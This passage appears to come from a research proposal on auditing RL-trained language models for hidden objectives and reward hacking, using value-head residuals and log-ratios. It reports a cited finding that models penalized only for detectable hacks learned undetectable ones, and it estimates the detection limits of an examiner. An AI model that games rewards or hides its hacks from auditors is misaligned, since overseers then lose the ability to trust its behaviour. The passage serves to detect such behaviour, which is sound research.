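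How much a bonus changes the policy depends on β. If using the phrase doesn't affect later rewards, a bonus of 0.05 at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of using it by e, or about 2.7. At the β of 0.0005 that Kang and colleagues used for mathematics, the same bonus would multiply the odds by e^100. The model would then use the phrase at almost every opportunity, and an examiner could notice this just by reading the answers.

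Ordinary errors in the value head would limit how small a bonus the examiner could detect. If residuals at the phrase have a standard deviation of 0.15, their average over 81 independent answers has a standard error of 0.017, a third of the bonus. For a bonus of 0.01, the examiner would need about 2,000 answers to get the standard error down to a third of the bonus. Averaging doesn't remove the head's consistent errors, so the examiner would also need the clean version's residuals at the same phrase to correct for them.

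The researchers should also confirm that each part works before giving the models to the examiner. The Wordle study had to withdraw one apparent hacker because its hack disappeared in a repeat test, so each planted objective should appear in more than one training run. To test the value head, the researchers can sample completions and score them with the full reward, including the bonus hidden from the examiner. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about final scores, since its PPO critic separated correct from incorrect mathematics answers with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. But those figures are for whole answers, and distinguishing the two bonuses requires accurate estimates of how value changes around a single phrase.

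The planted-reward experiment should also test whether, among answers to the same prompt, those with higher total rewards have higher log-ratios. If they don't, the policy is too far from the soft optimum for the residuals to be meaningful. This test is needed because log-ratios don't always track success. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* measured how much a hint changed the probability of each token in an answer. On competition mathematics, the resulting scores separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505. On biology questions, with a different model and kind of hint, the AUROC was between 0.813 and 0.924. These log-ratios compare a model with and without hints rather than before and after training, so this evidence is indirect.

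A further version could test reward hacking with a grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides suitable training tasks, in which the reward combines an intended part with a part that pays for a hack. In that paper, penalizing only detectable hacks led the models to learn undetectable ones. The models were trained with GRPO, which the experiment would have to replace with PPO. The examiner would analyse each model twice, once with the full training reward and once with only the intended part. The residuals should be close to zero in the first analysis, even though the model is hacking, and should show the hack in the second.
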